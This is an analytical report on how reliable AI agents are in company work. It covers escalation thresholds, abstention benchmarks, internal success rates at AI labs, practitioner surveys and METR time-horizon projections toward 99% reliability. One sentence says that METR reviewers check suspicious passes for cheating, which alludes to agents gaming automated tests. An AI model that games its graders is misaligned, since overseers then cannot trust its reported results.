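A company can also divide permissions among agents. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) describes a simulated company with eight agents that do the work and three that approve it. Each agent can use only its permitted tools and must pass on tasks that need others. Many companies similarly stop one employee from both requesting and approving a payment. Dividing permissions protects against errors only if the approving agent recognises them, which is less likely if it uses the same model as the agent that did the work.

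Agents can also fail by acting in the wrong order. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed agents that were asked to cancel a flight and book a seat on the next one. Some cancelled first, then found no suitable seat, leaving the customer without a flight. A harness could prevent this by blocking the cancellation until the airline has confirmed the new seat. Such rules need not cover everything an agent does, since only 176 of the benchmark's 541 tools could change anything.

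### Escalation

A company can also tell an agent to hand cases it is unsure about to a person. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) shows when this is worthwhile. If having a person handle a case costs c and a mistake costs w, the agent should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − c/w. For example, if a person's handling costs $5 and a mistake costs $100, the threshold is 95%.

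The rule works only if the agent accurately estimates its chance of being right and acts on that estimate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict human decisions on matters such as loan applications and hotel bookings, then choose whether to act on each prediction or escalate. The researchers told each model how accurate a simple statistical rule was in cases of that kind. GPT-5-mini became more likely to act than escalate once this accuracy passed about 53%, while the threshold for the smaller GPT-5-nano was about 91%. A company that switches models could therefore get a very different number of escalations without changing any instructions. When the models had to estimate their own accuracy, they overestimated it in 66% of the conditions tested.

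Telling models the costs of mistakes and escalations helped, especially if they also had time to reason. When a mistake cost four times as much as an escalation, GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. Training a small Qwen model to calculate the costs raised its share to almost 100%, but this fell to about 84% when the researchers removed the success rate, because the model made up its own. It had learned to use a success rate but not to estimate one, so a company may do better to supply rates from its own records for each type of case.

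Agents have more trouble when the reason to stop appears partway through a task. Liu and colleagues wrote 263 pairs of tasks, each with a sound version and a version with a single flaw, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two records that disagreed. An agent had to complete the sound version and decline or ask about the flawed one. An agent that always acted or always refused would score zero, and one that chose at random would score at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models scored below 50%. Models that were good at completing the sound tasks were not reliably good at declining the flawed ones. All the models date from before June 2026, and each attempted every task only once.

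Two studies suggest that escalation can improve. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) found that agents acted more safely in high-stakes situations when they had an explicit option to quit. In *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), Liu, Jiao and colleagues trained a separate controller to decide whether an agent should act, gather information or ask a person. They first recorded what happened when an agent took different actions from the same point in a task, since ordinary records contain only the action it took. The gain was small, at most 0.0575 in the benchmark's overall score with a small Qwen model.

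Thunk.AI, which sells workflow automation, reported much better results from its own benchmark of IT support work. Its press release, *Thunk.AI Achieves 99% Reliability Benchmark for AI-Agentic IT Service Management*, says its system, using GPT-4.1, escalated 6% of cases and handled the other 94% with 99% accuracy. At those rates, 10,000 cases would produce 600 escalations and about 94 errors in cases that nobody had reviewed. The release doesn't give the number of cases tested or the severity of the errors. The result illustrates what a well-designed process might achieve on defined workflows, but a buyer would need to repeat the test on its own cases.

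Companies can also give an agent independence gradually. ResolveAI's system first records what it would have done about each alert while engineers continue to handle the alerts themselves. It then takes over only the types of alert on which its record is good. This approach relies on measured results instead of the agent's confidence, but gathering enough evidence on a rare type of alert may take a long time.

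### Which tasks have cheap checks

Bay and Yearick name three kinds of work with unusually good automatic checks: code with tests, mathematical proofs that software can verify, and numerical problems with known answers. Most professional work has only partial checks.

| Work | Cheap check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Automatic tests | Faults that no test covers |
| Paying invoices | The invoice matches the order and delivery record | A false delivery record |
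| Repairing a server | Service recovers and the fix survives a restart | Damaged data |
| Preparing a tax return | The figures add up and match the source documents | A deduction the client could have claimed |
| Writing a legal memo | Every cited document exists | A misreading of the law |
| Advising on strategy | The figures match their sources | Poor judgement about what matters |

Tasks near the top of the table are likely to become dependable first, even if the underlying model is no better at them. When a check catches almost every failure, retries are safer and people have to review only the cases it flags. Developers can also use good checks to grade a model's practice attempts, which can improve the model. ResolveAI trained SRE-1 this way, raising its pass rate on the 49 incidents from 6.9% to 38.8%.

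The harm a mistake would do can change this order. A draft strategy paper has no good automatic check, but a manager can discard it with little harm, while a server repair may pass several checks and still destroy customer records. For legal and strategic advice, a person may have to repeat much of the work to find out whether it is right. Unless reviews become much faster than they were in OpenAI's GDPval study, the agents themselves will have to become more reliable at such work before companies can stop most of the checking.

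## What organisations that use AI agents report

Most organisations that use agents still have people approve or check much of the work. Few companies have published their agents' success rates on in-house jobs, but those rates justify the checks. At OpenAI in October 2026, agents finished slightly less than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Such figures cover work with the vague requests and awkward systems that benchmark designers tend to leave out. But every figure also depends on which jobs people chose to give the agents.

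### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) describes how often coding agents succeed at tasks from the company's researchers, including people who build research infrastructure. OpenAI used an AI classifier to look for evidence of how each task turned out, then grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed.

This method leaves a lot of room for error. The task lengths are estimates, not timings of people doing the same work. OpenAI also excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If a third of tasks had uncertain outcomes and 45% of the others succeeded, the success rate for all tasks could be anywhere from 30% to 63%. Tasks also counted as successful even if people had intervened, which happened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours over the previous six months.

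In November, OpenAI's follow-up with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated how often agents completed tasks on their own. Between March and October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that changes in which tasks researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

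In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in the November figures, agents working alone completed only about a third of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, so the system is still far from dependable on tasks that take days.

### The length of task that agents complete 80% of the time

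In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate the length of the longest tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. His estimate is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google DeepMind, far less than the hours that agents manage on benchmark tasks from METR, an evaluation group.

Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to allow for researchers who set ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the tools that agents use, so OpenAI's own data would give less than 16 minutes. The adjusted figure is the fairer measure of the agent's ability, but a company that wants to know how many jobs agents will complete needs the unadjusted one, because its own staff will also set ambiguous tasks and its tools will break.

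Google DeepMind published its data when it released Gemini 4 Argon in October. The data cover a single period, so they don't show a trend. The gap between nine and 16 minutes is poor evidence that OpenAI's agents are better, since Naam adjusted only OpenAI's figure and the two companies' researchers set different tasks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the model's safety report, finds that some parts of AI research are becoming automated, but that people remain involved and the whole process has not sped up significantly.

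Agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks but need tasks as short as 16 minutes to reach 80%. A rough calculation shows how both can be true. It assumes that typical tasks in OpenAI's two groups take three hours and six hours, and that the odds of success (successes per failure) fall by the same factor each time task length doubles. In October the odds were 0.85 at three hours and 0.54 at six, so each doubling cut them by about 37%. An 80% success rate means odds of 4, which requires halving the three-hour length between three and four times, to about 11 to 23 minutes.

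| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours, reported | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours, reported | 13% | 35% |
| Task length at 50% success, calculated | about 55 minutes | about 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Task length at 80% success, calculated | about 13 minutes | about 17 minutes |

On this calculation, the length of task that agents complete 50% of the time more than doubled in seven months, while the length they complete 80% of the time hardly changed. The 80% figures are much less certain, because they come from extending a line through two points to tasks far shorter than either, and rounding in the published rates could move them by several minutes. But Naam, working from more of the data, also found that the 80% length grew slowly between June and October. If that is right, agents at OpenAI have mostly become better at long tasks that they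 still often fail, and companies that need dependable work have gained less than the headline rates suggest.

### Which kinds of work succeeded

Agents' success at OpenAI depended more on the kind of work than on its length. Success rates differed by 11 percentage points between the two length groups, and by 54 between the kinds of work with the highest and lowest rates. OpenAI's summary gives three of the rates below. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports three more, for August to October. The other two come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

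| Work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing the code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

Some rows are broad categories and others are single tasks, so they may overlap. Even so, agents did best at watching and explaining things and worst at building or starting them. Agents were similarly better at diagnosing computer faults than repairing them in tests.

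The bottom row is a reason not to treat all programming as one kind of work. Code that runs models for users has to be fast and fit in with a large private system, and automatic tests may not check either. An agent could be excellent at small programs and still be unable to change a company's main product safely.

### Why people pay for agents that often fail

OpenAI's researchers value these agents highly despite the failures. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day at list prices, up 62% from September. OpenAI asked researchers how much of their team's headcount they would trade to keep the agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. When a separate question asked about the team's computing power, the median answer was 30%. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to having a mid-career engineer who used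 a 2024 model.

These answers make sense if failures have minor consequences. A researcher can start several agents, read their output and discard the bad work. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once. The researcher still has to identify the bad work, and according to TechRadar, tasks that look finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. The agents may already be good enough for this work by the standard of lower total cost, but their popularity is very weak evidence that they could do it without an expert checking their output.

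Anthropic's internal figures also cover supervised work. Infobae reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026. "Led" means the model could do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. None of the measured tasks ran entirely without people.

### How much autonomy companies allow

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan and colleagues, 2025) is an early study of agents outside the AI companies. It draws on interviews with 20 teams that had put agents into use and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom worked on deployed systems. According to the summary in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 68% of the production agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate their work, and 70% used standard models with written instructions instead of specially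 trained ones. Reliability was the biggest problem in development.

These teams got dependable results mostly by limiting what the agent did. A ten-step limit gives small errors little chance to compound, but it also means the survey provides little evidence of how agents would perform if companies let them work for hours. Agents have improved a great deal since 2025, so the limits are probably looser now, especially in programming.

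Better models may not remove every reason for keeping people involved. *RecSys Factory* (2026) describes a system for maintaining the software that recommends items to a company's customers. When something goes wrong, an agent writes a diagnosis, drafts a change and sends both to a human operator in the company's messaging app. The designers kept the operator for two reasons. Some of the agent's diagnoses made sense on the evidence it had but broke business rules it had no access to. Operators also sometimes rejected a sensible change because of something nobody had written down, such as an upcoming sales campaign or a freeze required by regulators.

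A more capable model could still fail in both cases, because the information isn't in its files. The company would have to record its rules and plans where the agent could find them, which is slow work that has little to do with AI. The evidence for this system is limited, because the reported trial lasted eight days and covered 16 runs by test users.

### Surveys of people who run computer systems

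In October 2026, Splunk, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, published a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries. Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* reports that 62% frequently rely on agents to work out why their systems broke, and that more than half have no way to measure whether the agents are right.

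The second result makes the first hard to interpret, because frequent use could mean that agents are usually right or that they produce quick suggestions for engineers to check. A large majority of respondents said agents help them notice problems sooner, and many said recovery is faster, but 14% said recovery had become slower since agents arrived. One possible cause is the time engineers spend checking an agent's reasoning before they trust its answer, which the article calls the verification tax.

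Respondents also seem to overestimate their ability to catch errors. While 58% said they can reliably tell when a model has invented an answer, more than half can't measure whether their agents are right. If everyone was asked both questions, at least 8% of respondents gave both answers. Someone who can't measure an agent's accuracy has little basis for saying they reliably catch its invented answers.

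The other survey concerned how much agents may do on their own. In May, theCUBE Research asked 330 IT professionals how they use AI in decisions about computer networks. TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* (2026) gives the answers:

| Use of AI in network decisions | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Alerts only | 1.2% |
| Recommendations only | 10% |
| Recommendations, with automation that a person triggers | 60% |
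| Autonomous actions | 28.5% |

Bob Laliberte, the analyst who ran the survey, said that earlier versions usually found about 20% using autonomous actions. The rise is probably real, but with 330 respondents the 28.5% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, and the earlier figure is Laliberte's summary of several surveys. The question also treats an agent that restarts one piece of equipment the same as one that redesigns the network, so the results don't show what share of decisions agents make alone.

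Survey respondents then chose the biggest barrier to adopting agentic AI for autonomous actions. The top answer, chosen by 59.7%, was "Trust or time to validate and be comfortable with the technology". Because this answer combines distrust with a lack of staff time, it doesn't separate companies that need better agents because theirs keep failing from companies that might find, once they had time to test them, that agents already work.

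Small differences in survey wording can produce much larger numbers. TechTarget also cites a May survey by the research firm Omdia, in which 81% of 400 IT and cybersecurity professionals in North America named IT operations as an area where they were using, piloting or planning to use agents. A company that had only planned a trial would count towards the 81%, so the figure is evidence of interest in agents but not of whether they work.

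### How selection distorts the figures

Companies tend to deploy agents where mistakes do little harm, so the work agents do now is not a representative sample of professional work. In Splunk's survey, agents were commonly used to find root causes, adjust alerts and draft instructions for engineers. Writing new code was the least common use, and about a quarter of respondents never let an agent do it. Engineers can reverse a bad alert setting in a minute, but bad code in a live product may affect every customer. A company could therefore report years of trouble-free use without learning whether its agents are safe to use for important work.

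People also hand over the tasks they expect to go well, which can raise an average considerably. Suppose researchers give agents two kinds of task in equal numbers, monitoring training runs and writing code to run finished models. At OpenAI's rates of 79% and 25%, the average would be 52%. If monitoring then grew to four-fifths of the tasks, the average would rise to 68% even though the agents were no better at either kind.

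The measured rate can also understate progress, because people give agents harder and vaguer tasks as the agents improve. OpenAI found in September that its researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level work. Grouping tasks by length removes part of this effect, but one three-hour task can be much harder than another. The rise from 23% to 46% could therefore be larger or smaller than the true improvement. OpenAI could find out by giving old and new models the same sample of past requests.

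A study of agents in production can also miss companies that tried an agent, found it too unreliable and went back to doing the work by hand. Its respondents may therefore be unusually good at deploying agents, or have work that suits them unusually well.

Finally, vendors choose what to publish. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* points out that OpenAI sells the Codex coding agent and supplied every number behind its claim that 98% of employees use it. High adoption is also a poor measure of reliability when the employer makes the product and has good reason to encourage its use. Splunk sells monitoring, so it has a similar interest in showing that companies can't monitor their agents. OpenAI's low success rates are more believable than its adoption figures, because a company trying only to sell Codex would be unlikely to publish a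 25% success rate on an important kind of programming. But OpenAI also wants to reassure the public that people still control its research, which gives it some reason to publish what agents can't do.

### Where these reports agree with benchmarks

Reports from inside companies support several benchmark findings: agents' success varies greatly between kinds of work, they are better at finding problems than at fixing them, and they miss requirements that are scattered or unwritten. This agreement makes it less likely that the weaknesses come from how researchers design tests.

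The success rates are harder to reconcile. The best model passed more than 80% of APEX-Agents tasks, while agents at OpenAI completed 46% of somewhat longer tasks. But the best result on DAYJOB, the test of tax work, was about 11%. OpenAI's rates fall between the two benchmark results, so benchmarks don't always overstate how well agents do in practice.

How well AI agents perform depends a lot on how neat their tasks are. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that tasks at work often depend on one another, that goals change along the way and that people may disagree about whether the result is good. AI systems tend to score much lower on benchmarks with these features, such as AA-Briefcase.

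*Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026) is closer to real work because it recreates a project that engineers had already delivered to a business customer. The product turns plain-language questions into database queries. Fifteen models had to discover requirements that the researchers had withheld and then build the system. The strongest models recovered more than 80% of the requirements, but only 25% of the runs that built the system met all three acceptance criteria. The study covers a single customer, so another project could give quite different results. It recommends that people review the requirements and the plan, which is much less work than checking every line of the finished system.

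Findings differ on whether agents do worse on longer tasks. Agents on the Remote Labor Index did no worse on projects that had taken freelancers longer, whereas at OpenAI they did worse on longer tasks. The freelance projects are so varied that differences between kinds of work could hide an effect of length. OpenAI's tasks are more alike, so its data are probably the better guide for a company deciding whether to break a long job of one kind into shorter ones.

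More than a quarter of theCUBE's respondents reported autonomous actions by agents in their networks, although even the best agent in the repair benchmarks failed more than a third of the time on demanding faults. These companies may simply be taking a risk, but a company can also limit an agent to a few actions that it has tested and can undo. That is much easier for an agent than a benchmark that gives it an unfamiliar fault and broad permissions. In TechTarget's article, Jonathan Lebert of the consultancy Booz Allen recommends such an arrangement, with agents deciding what to do next while conventional software validates and carries out each action.

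## Projections from measured trends

Two research groups have tracked AI for long enough to project a trend. METR measures how long a software task can be before models start to fail it. MIT FutureTech asks workers whether AI does text tasks from their own occupations well enough. If these trends continue far beyond the existing data, AI would reach a 99% success rate on METR's eight-hour software tasks by about early 2028, but on MIT FutureTech's ordinary text tasks only in about 2036.

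### How METR measures a time horizon

A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

METR describes how it measures time horizons in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent then attempts each task several times, a program marks each attempt pass or fail, and reviewers check suspicious passes for cheating. The set has 228 tasks (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). For 29% of them, METR had no valid timing and used an expert's estimate instead.

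METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the success rate to p and solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The term in brackets is 1 at 50%, so the horizon is h. The term is 1/4 at 80% and 1/99 at 99%.

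By this measure, GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of about four minutes in 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours in February 2026. The second figure is very uncertain. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and too few were difficult enough to show its upper limit.

A 50% horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time on average, but its success rate varies widely between tasks of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model repeated a task, all its runs had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent and METR's curve were exactly right. An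 agent may therefore do one kind of two-hour job dependably even if its average success rate on two-hour jobs is poor.

### Longer tasks and a faster trend

By spring 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for METR's existing tasks to measure reliably. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November with much longer tasks and put the doubling time of the horizon at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had estimated doubling times of 196.5 days over the whole record and 130.8 days, or about 4.3 months, for models released since 2023.

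The rate of growth in time horizons seems to be better established than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error in the timings, as large as the usual difference between people, could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

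With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error shifts any projected date by only about four months.

The November update also included more open-ended tasks, on which the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs clearly useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. It is harder to train models on such work than on coding or mathematics, because it can take months to find out whether, for example, a choice of research direction was right. Much legal and strategic work is also slow to verify, so the 3.6-month doubling time is poor evidence of how quickly models will improve at it.

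### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

METR reports time horizons at 50% and 80% success rates. A company that wants to stop checking an agent's work would care more about the 99% horizon, but METR says measuring it accurately would take many more tasks. The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes it hard to design them and to time people reliably. The result would depend heavily on the choice of method and on any broken tasks.

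Testing a long 99% horizon directly would take a lot of human work. Supporting a claim of 99% reliability on eight-hour tasks requires 299 failure-free runs. If each run used a different task, timing just one person on each would take about 2,400 hours.

In March 2026, METR examined how much its results depended on the choice of curve, and one of its experiments shows how easily a 99% figure could change. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. METR's curve gives such failures almost no probability, so a few of them can make the whole fitted curve too shallow. METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this can only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to just over two hours. The formula gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds from the original figures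 and about four minutes from the changed ones.

### From 17 hours at 50% to minutes at 99%

Suppose a model has time horizons of about 17 hours at 50% success and four hours at 80%. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the four-hour figure for Claude Mythos Preview. The 17-hour figure falls just inside the range that METR calls unreliable.

The slope β of METR's curve can be calculated from the 50% horizon of 17 hours and the 80% horizon of 4 hours. Since 4 = 17 × (1/4)^(1/β), 1/β is about 1.04. The 99% horizon is therefore 17 × (1/99)^1.04 hours, or about eight minutes.

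The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model in 2025. It gives an agent a constant chance of failing for each minute of human work in the task, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The success rate then halves with every additional 17 hours:

success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

This is the formula for compounding errors over many steps, with time in place of steps, and it also assumes that agents never recover from a mistake. The only measurement it needs is the 50% horizon. A 50% horizon of 17 hours gives a 99% horizon of 17 × ln(1/0.99) / ln 2 hours, or about 15 minutes.

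| Success rate | Horizon on METR's curve | Horizon with a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17 hours | 17 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours | 5 hours 30 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 45 minutes | 2 hours 35 minutes |
| 95% | 47 minutes | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| 99% | 8 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 99.9% | 45 seconds | 1 minute 30 seconds |

Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of five and a half hours here, not the assumed four. If it starts from four hours instead, it predicts a 99% horizon of about 11 minutes. METR has also tried a Weibull curve, which extends Ord's model by letting the failure rate rise or fall during a task. It predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as METR's usual curve. A Weibull curve through both assumed horizons gives a 99% horizon of about five minutes.

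Those answers are fairly close, but all of them assume that an agent's failure rate shrinks towards zero as tasks get shorter. METR also tried a version in which a model fails one in 200 of even the easiest tasks. With success capped at 99.5%, the 99% horizon in the example falls to about four minutes, and no task is short enough for the model to reach 99.9%. Reaching 99.9% would then require getting rid of careless errors, which longer horizons might not do.

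Comparing models gives another reason for caution. The same formula gives about 20 seconds for Claude Opus 4.6 and eight minutes for the model in the example, although the second model's 50% horizon is only 1.4 times as long. A 25-fold improvement in a few months is hard to believe, and the difference more probably reflects noise in the slopes.

### When the 99% horizon would reach a working day

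If the slope stays the same, the 99% horizon doubles as often as the 50% horizon. Going from eight minutes to eight hours takes 5.8 doublings on METR's curve, and starting from 15 minutes takes five. The projections in the table start in May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview, and extrapolate far beyond the data.

| Doubling time | METR's curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (November 2026 estimate) | February 2028 | November 2027 |
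| 4.3 months (models since 2023) | June 2028 | February 2028 |
| 6.5 months (whole record) | June 2029 | January 2029 |

On METR's curve, a model that succeeds at 99% of tasks that take people eight hours would succeed at half of those that take about 970 hours, or roughly six months of full-time work. Before the November update, the longest tasks in METR's set took about 30 hours, and nobody knows whether the curve holds for tasks so much longer.

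Using Ord's curve instead of METR's changes the projected date by only three to five months. The assumption that the slope stays constant matters more. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends on its benchmark. But if AI systems keep making careless errors on short tasks, the 50% horizon could keep doubling while the 99% horizon barely changes.

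Even if the dates are right, they apply to self-contained software tasks with clear instructions and automatic grading. METR's two-hour tasks are those that a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project could do in two hours. Someone who does that work every day would often be much faster. An agent with a 99% horizon of eight hours might therefore replace much less than a day of an experienced employee's work.

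### Are equal jumps in the horizon equally hard?

METR's curve is based on the assumption that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on the results of 26 models. They let the data determine how difficulty rises with the time a task takes a human, rather than assuming a straight line.

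Task difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length over most of the range, but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The non-linear version also predicted results on unseen tasks better than the straight line on all 12 measures.

Nguyen and Fithian say explicitly that they don't challenge the exponential growth. The corrections mostly affect older models with horizons of 2–15 minutes, while the old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. When they estimated each model's ability directly and rescaled it, the results were almost identical to METR's horizons. So METR's chart may be a good record of progress even where the number of minutes is misleading.

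The criticism applies more strongly to a 99% horizon. For the example model, that horizon is eight or 15 minutes, which is in the flat region. If two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard, a small improvement or a small measurement error could move the 99% horizon from two minutes to 30. Progress would then look sudden up to 30 minutes and slower afterwards, so a constant doubling time is a poor assumption for this part of the range.

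Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason why tasks longer than those in the existing set should follow the same line. Very long tasks could be unusually easy or hard for their length. The projection to 2028 assumes that the line continues to about 970 hours.

### MIT FutureTech's rising success rates

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a study of US occupations by Mertens and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, covers much more of the economy. Across more than 60,000 worker ratings, the share of AI work judged acceptable rose from about 60% in mid-2024 to over 70% by late 2025. The study projects 88–97% by 2030 if the trend continues. An earlier version, from April 2026, called its findings preliminary and referred only to thousands of evaluations.

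These rates are for minimally sufficient quality, meaning work that is just good enough to use. Many employers want better than that from a lawyer or an analyst, and would have to wait longer for it. The number of failures also differs fourfold across the projected range. A company that gives an agent 10,000 jobs would get 300 unusable results at a 97% success rate and 1,200 at 88%.

Extending the trend to 99% requires choosing a scale. A straight line through the percentages would gain two points a quarter and pass 100% in 2029, which is impossible. A common solution is to assume that the odds of success grow by a constant factor each quarter, so that the logarithm of the odds follows a straight line.

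At 60% the odds are 1.5, and at 70% they are 2.33. They therefore grew by a factor of about 1.56 in five quarters. A 90% success rate needs odds of 9, and 99% needs odds of 99. At the same pace, the dates would be:

| Average success rate | Approximate date |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2029 |
| 95% | 2031 |
| 99% | 2036 |
| 99.9% | 2043 |

At this pace, each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99%, takes about six and a half years. The 90% date is consistent with the study's projection for 2030, but the later dates are extrapolations beyond it and are sensitive to rounding. If the late-2025 rate was 72% instead of 70%, the trend reaches 99% in about 2034. If the mid-2024 rate was 62%, it reaches 99% in about 2038.

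This average covers many kinds of work, and AI may do some of them far more reliably than others. A company whose tasks are among the more reliable kinds could therefore stop much of its checking years before the average reaches 99%.

### Why task length matters more in METR's results

METR finds that success falls steeply as tasks get longer, while the MIT study finds that length has much less effect. Both can be right, because METR's tasks come from a few related technical fields, where a longer task usually means more code to write and more chances to go wrong. Across many occupations, the kind of work may matter far more than how long it takes. For video-understanding tasks, METR also found only a weak link between the time a task takes a human and AI success.

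Mixing different kinds of work flattens the curve. For example, suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of six minutes on one kind of work and 100 hours on another, and β is 1 for both. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary this widely, by several orders of magnitude.

| | One-hour tasks | Eight-hour tasks | One-hour tasks after both horizons double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind with a six-minute horizon | 9% | 1% | 17% |
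| Kind with a 100-hour horizon | 99% | 93% | 99.5% |
| Average of the two | 54% | 47% | 58% |

Average success falls only seven percentage points between one-hour and eight-hour tasks, although length has a strong effect within each kind of work. If every kind of work had the same one-hour horizon, success would fall from 50% to 11%.

Mixing kinds of work with different horizons also makes progress look slower. When both horizons double, average success on one-hour tasks rises from 54% to 58%. For a single kind of work with a one-hour horizon, the same doubling would raise success from 50% to 67%. On METR's recent trend, the odds of success on a software task of a given length double about every four months, while in the MIT study they took about two years. Mixing probably explains part of the difference between the two projections.

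The grading also differs. METR usually grades with programs that check whether the result meets a precise condition, and one mistake in a long piece of code can fail that check. A worker judging a report can accept it despite a weak paragraph, so a longer report isn't much more likely to fail outright. Errors in the estimates of task length also flatten the relationship between length and success. On METR's tasks, about 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of the estimated true length. A study with less careful timings would find an even weaker relationship.

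Training may also have widened the gap, because developers have concentrated on coding and other work that software can check. The two studies also cover different periods. METR's latest estimate includes models from 2026, whereas the MIT success rates stop in late 2025. If progress has sped up since then, the 2036 projection is too late.

A company should therefore use METR's trend for programming tasks with good automatic tests, and the MIT trend for general text work. Neither is a good guide to repairing live servers or making payments, where an agent acts on real systems and a mistake may be hard to undo.

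### Does the trend hold inside companies?

Naam argues that METR's chart, and forecasts based on it, greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. He puts the 80% horizon, the length of task that agents complete successfully 80% of the time, at about 16 minutes for work inside OpenAI and nine minutes for work inside Google DeepMind. The comparable estimates derived from METR's data are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

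Naam compares the companies' data with horizons that he estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that combines many benchmarks, and that METR didn't measure directly. His estimates use a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points, so any error in that rule affects his ratios. With the four hours he gives for Claude Mythos Preview, the ratios are 15 and 27, but these probably understate the gap because the companies' data include newer models.

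Some of the gap also comes from how each side estimates task length. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, while an expert who knows it could be up to ten times faster. Naam accepts this, but notes that dividing his ratios by ten still leaves METR-based horizons three to four times too long. METR has also found further reasons for a gap in its own work. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

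Naam is right that METR's time horizons don't measure the length of job an agent can do in an office, but the trend could still hold. If horizons at work also doubled every 3.6 months, even a 41-fold gap would put them only 19 months behind METR's.

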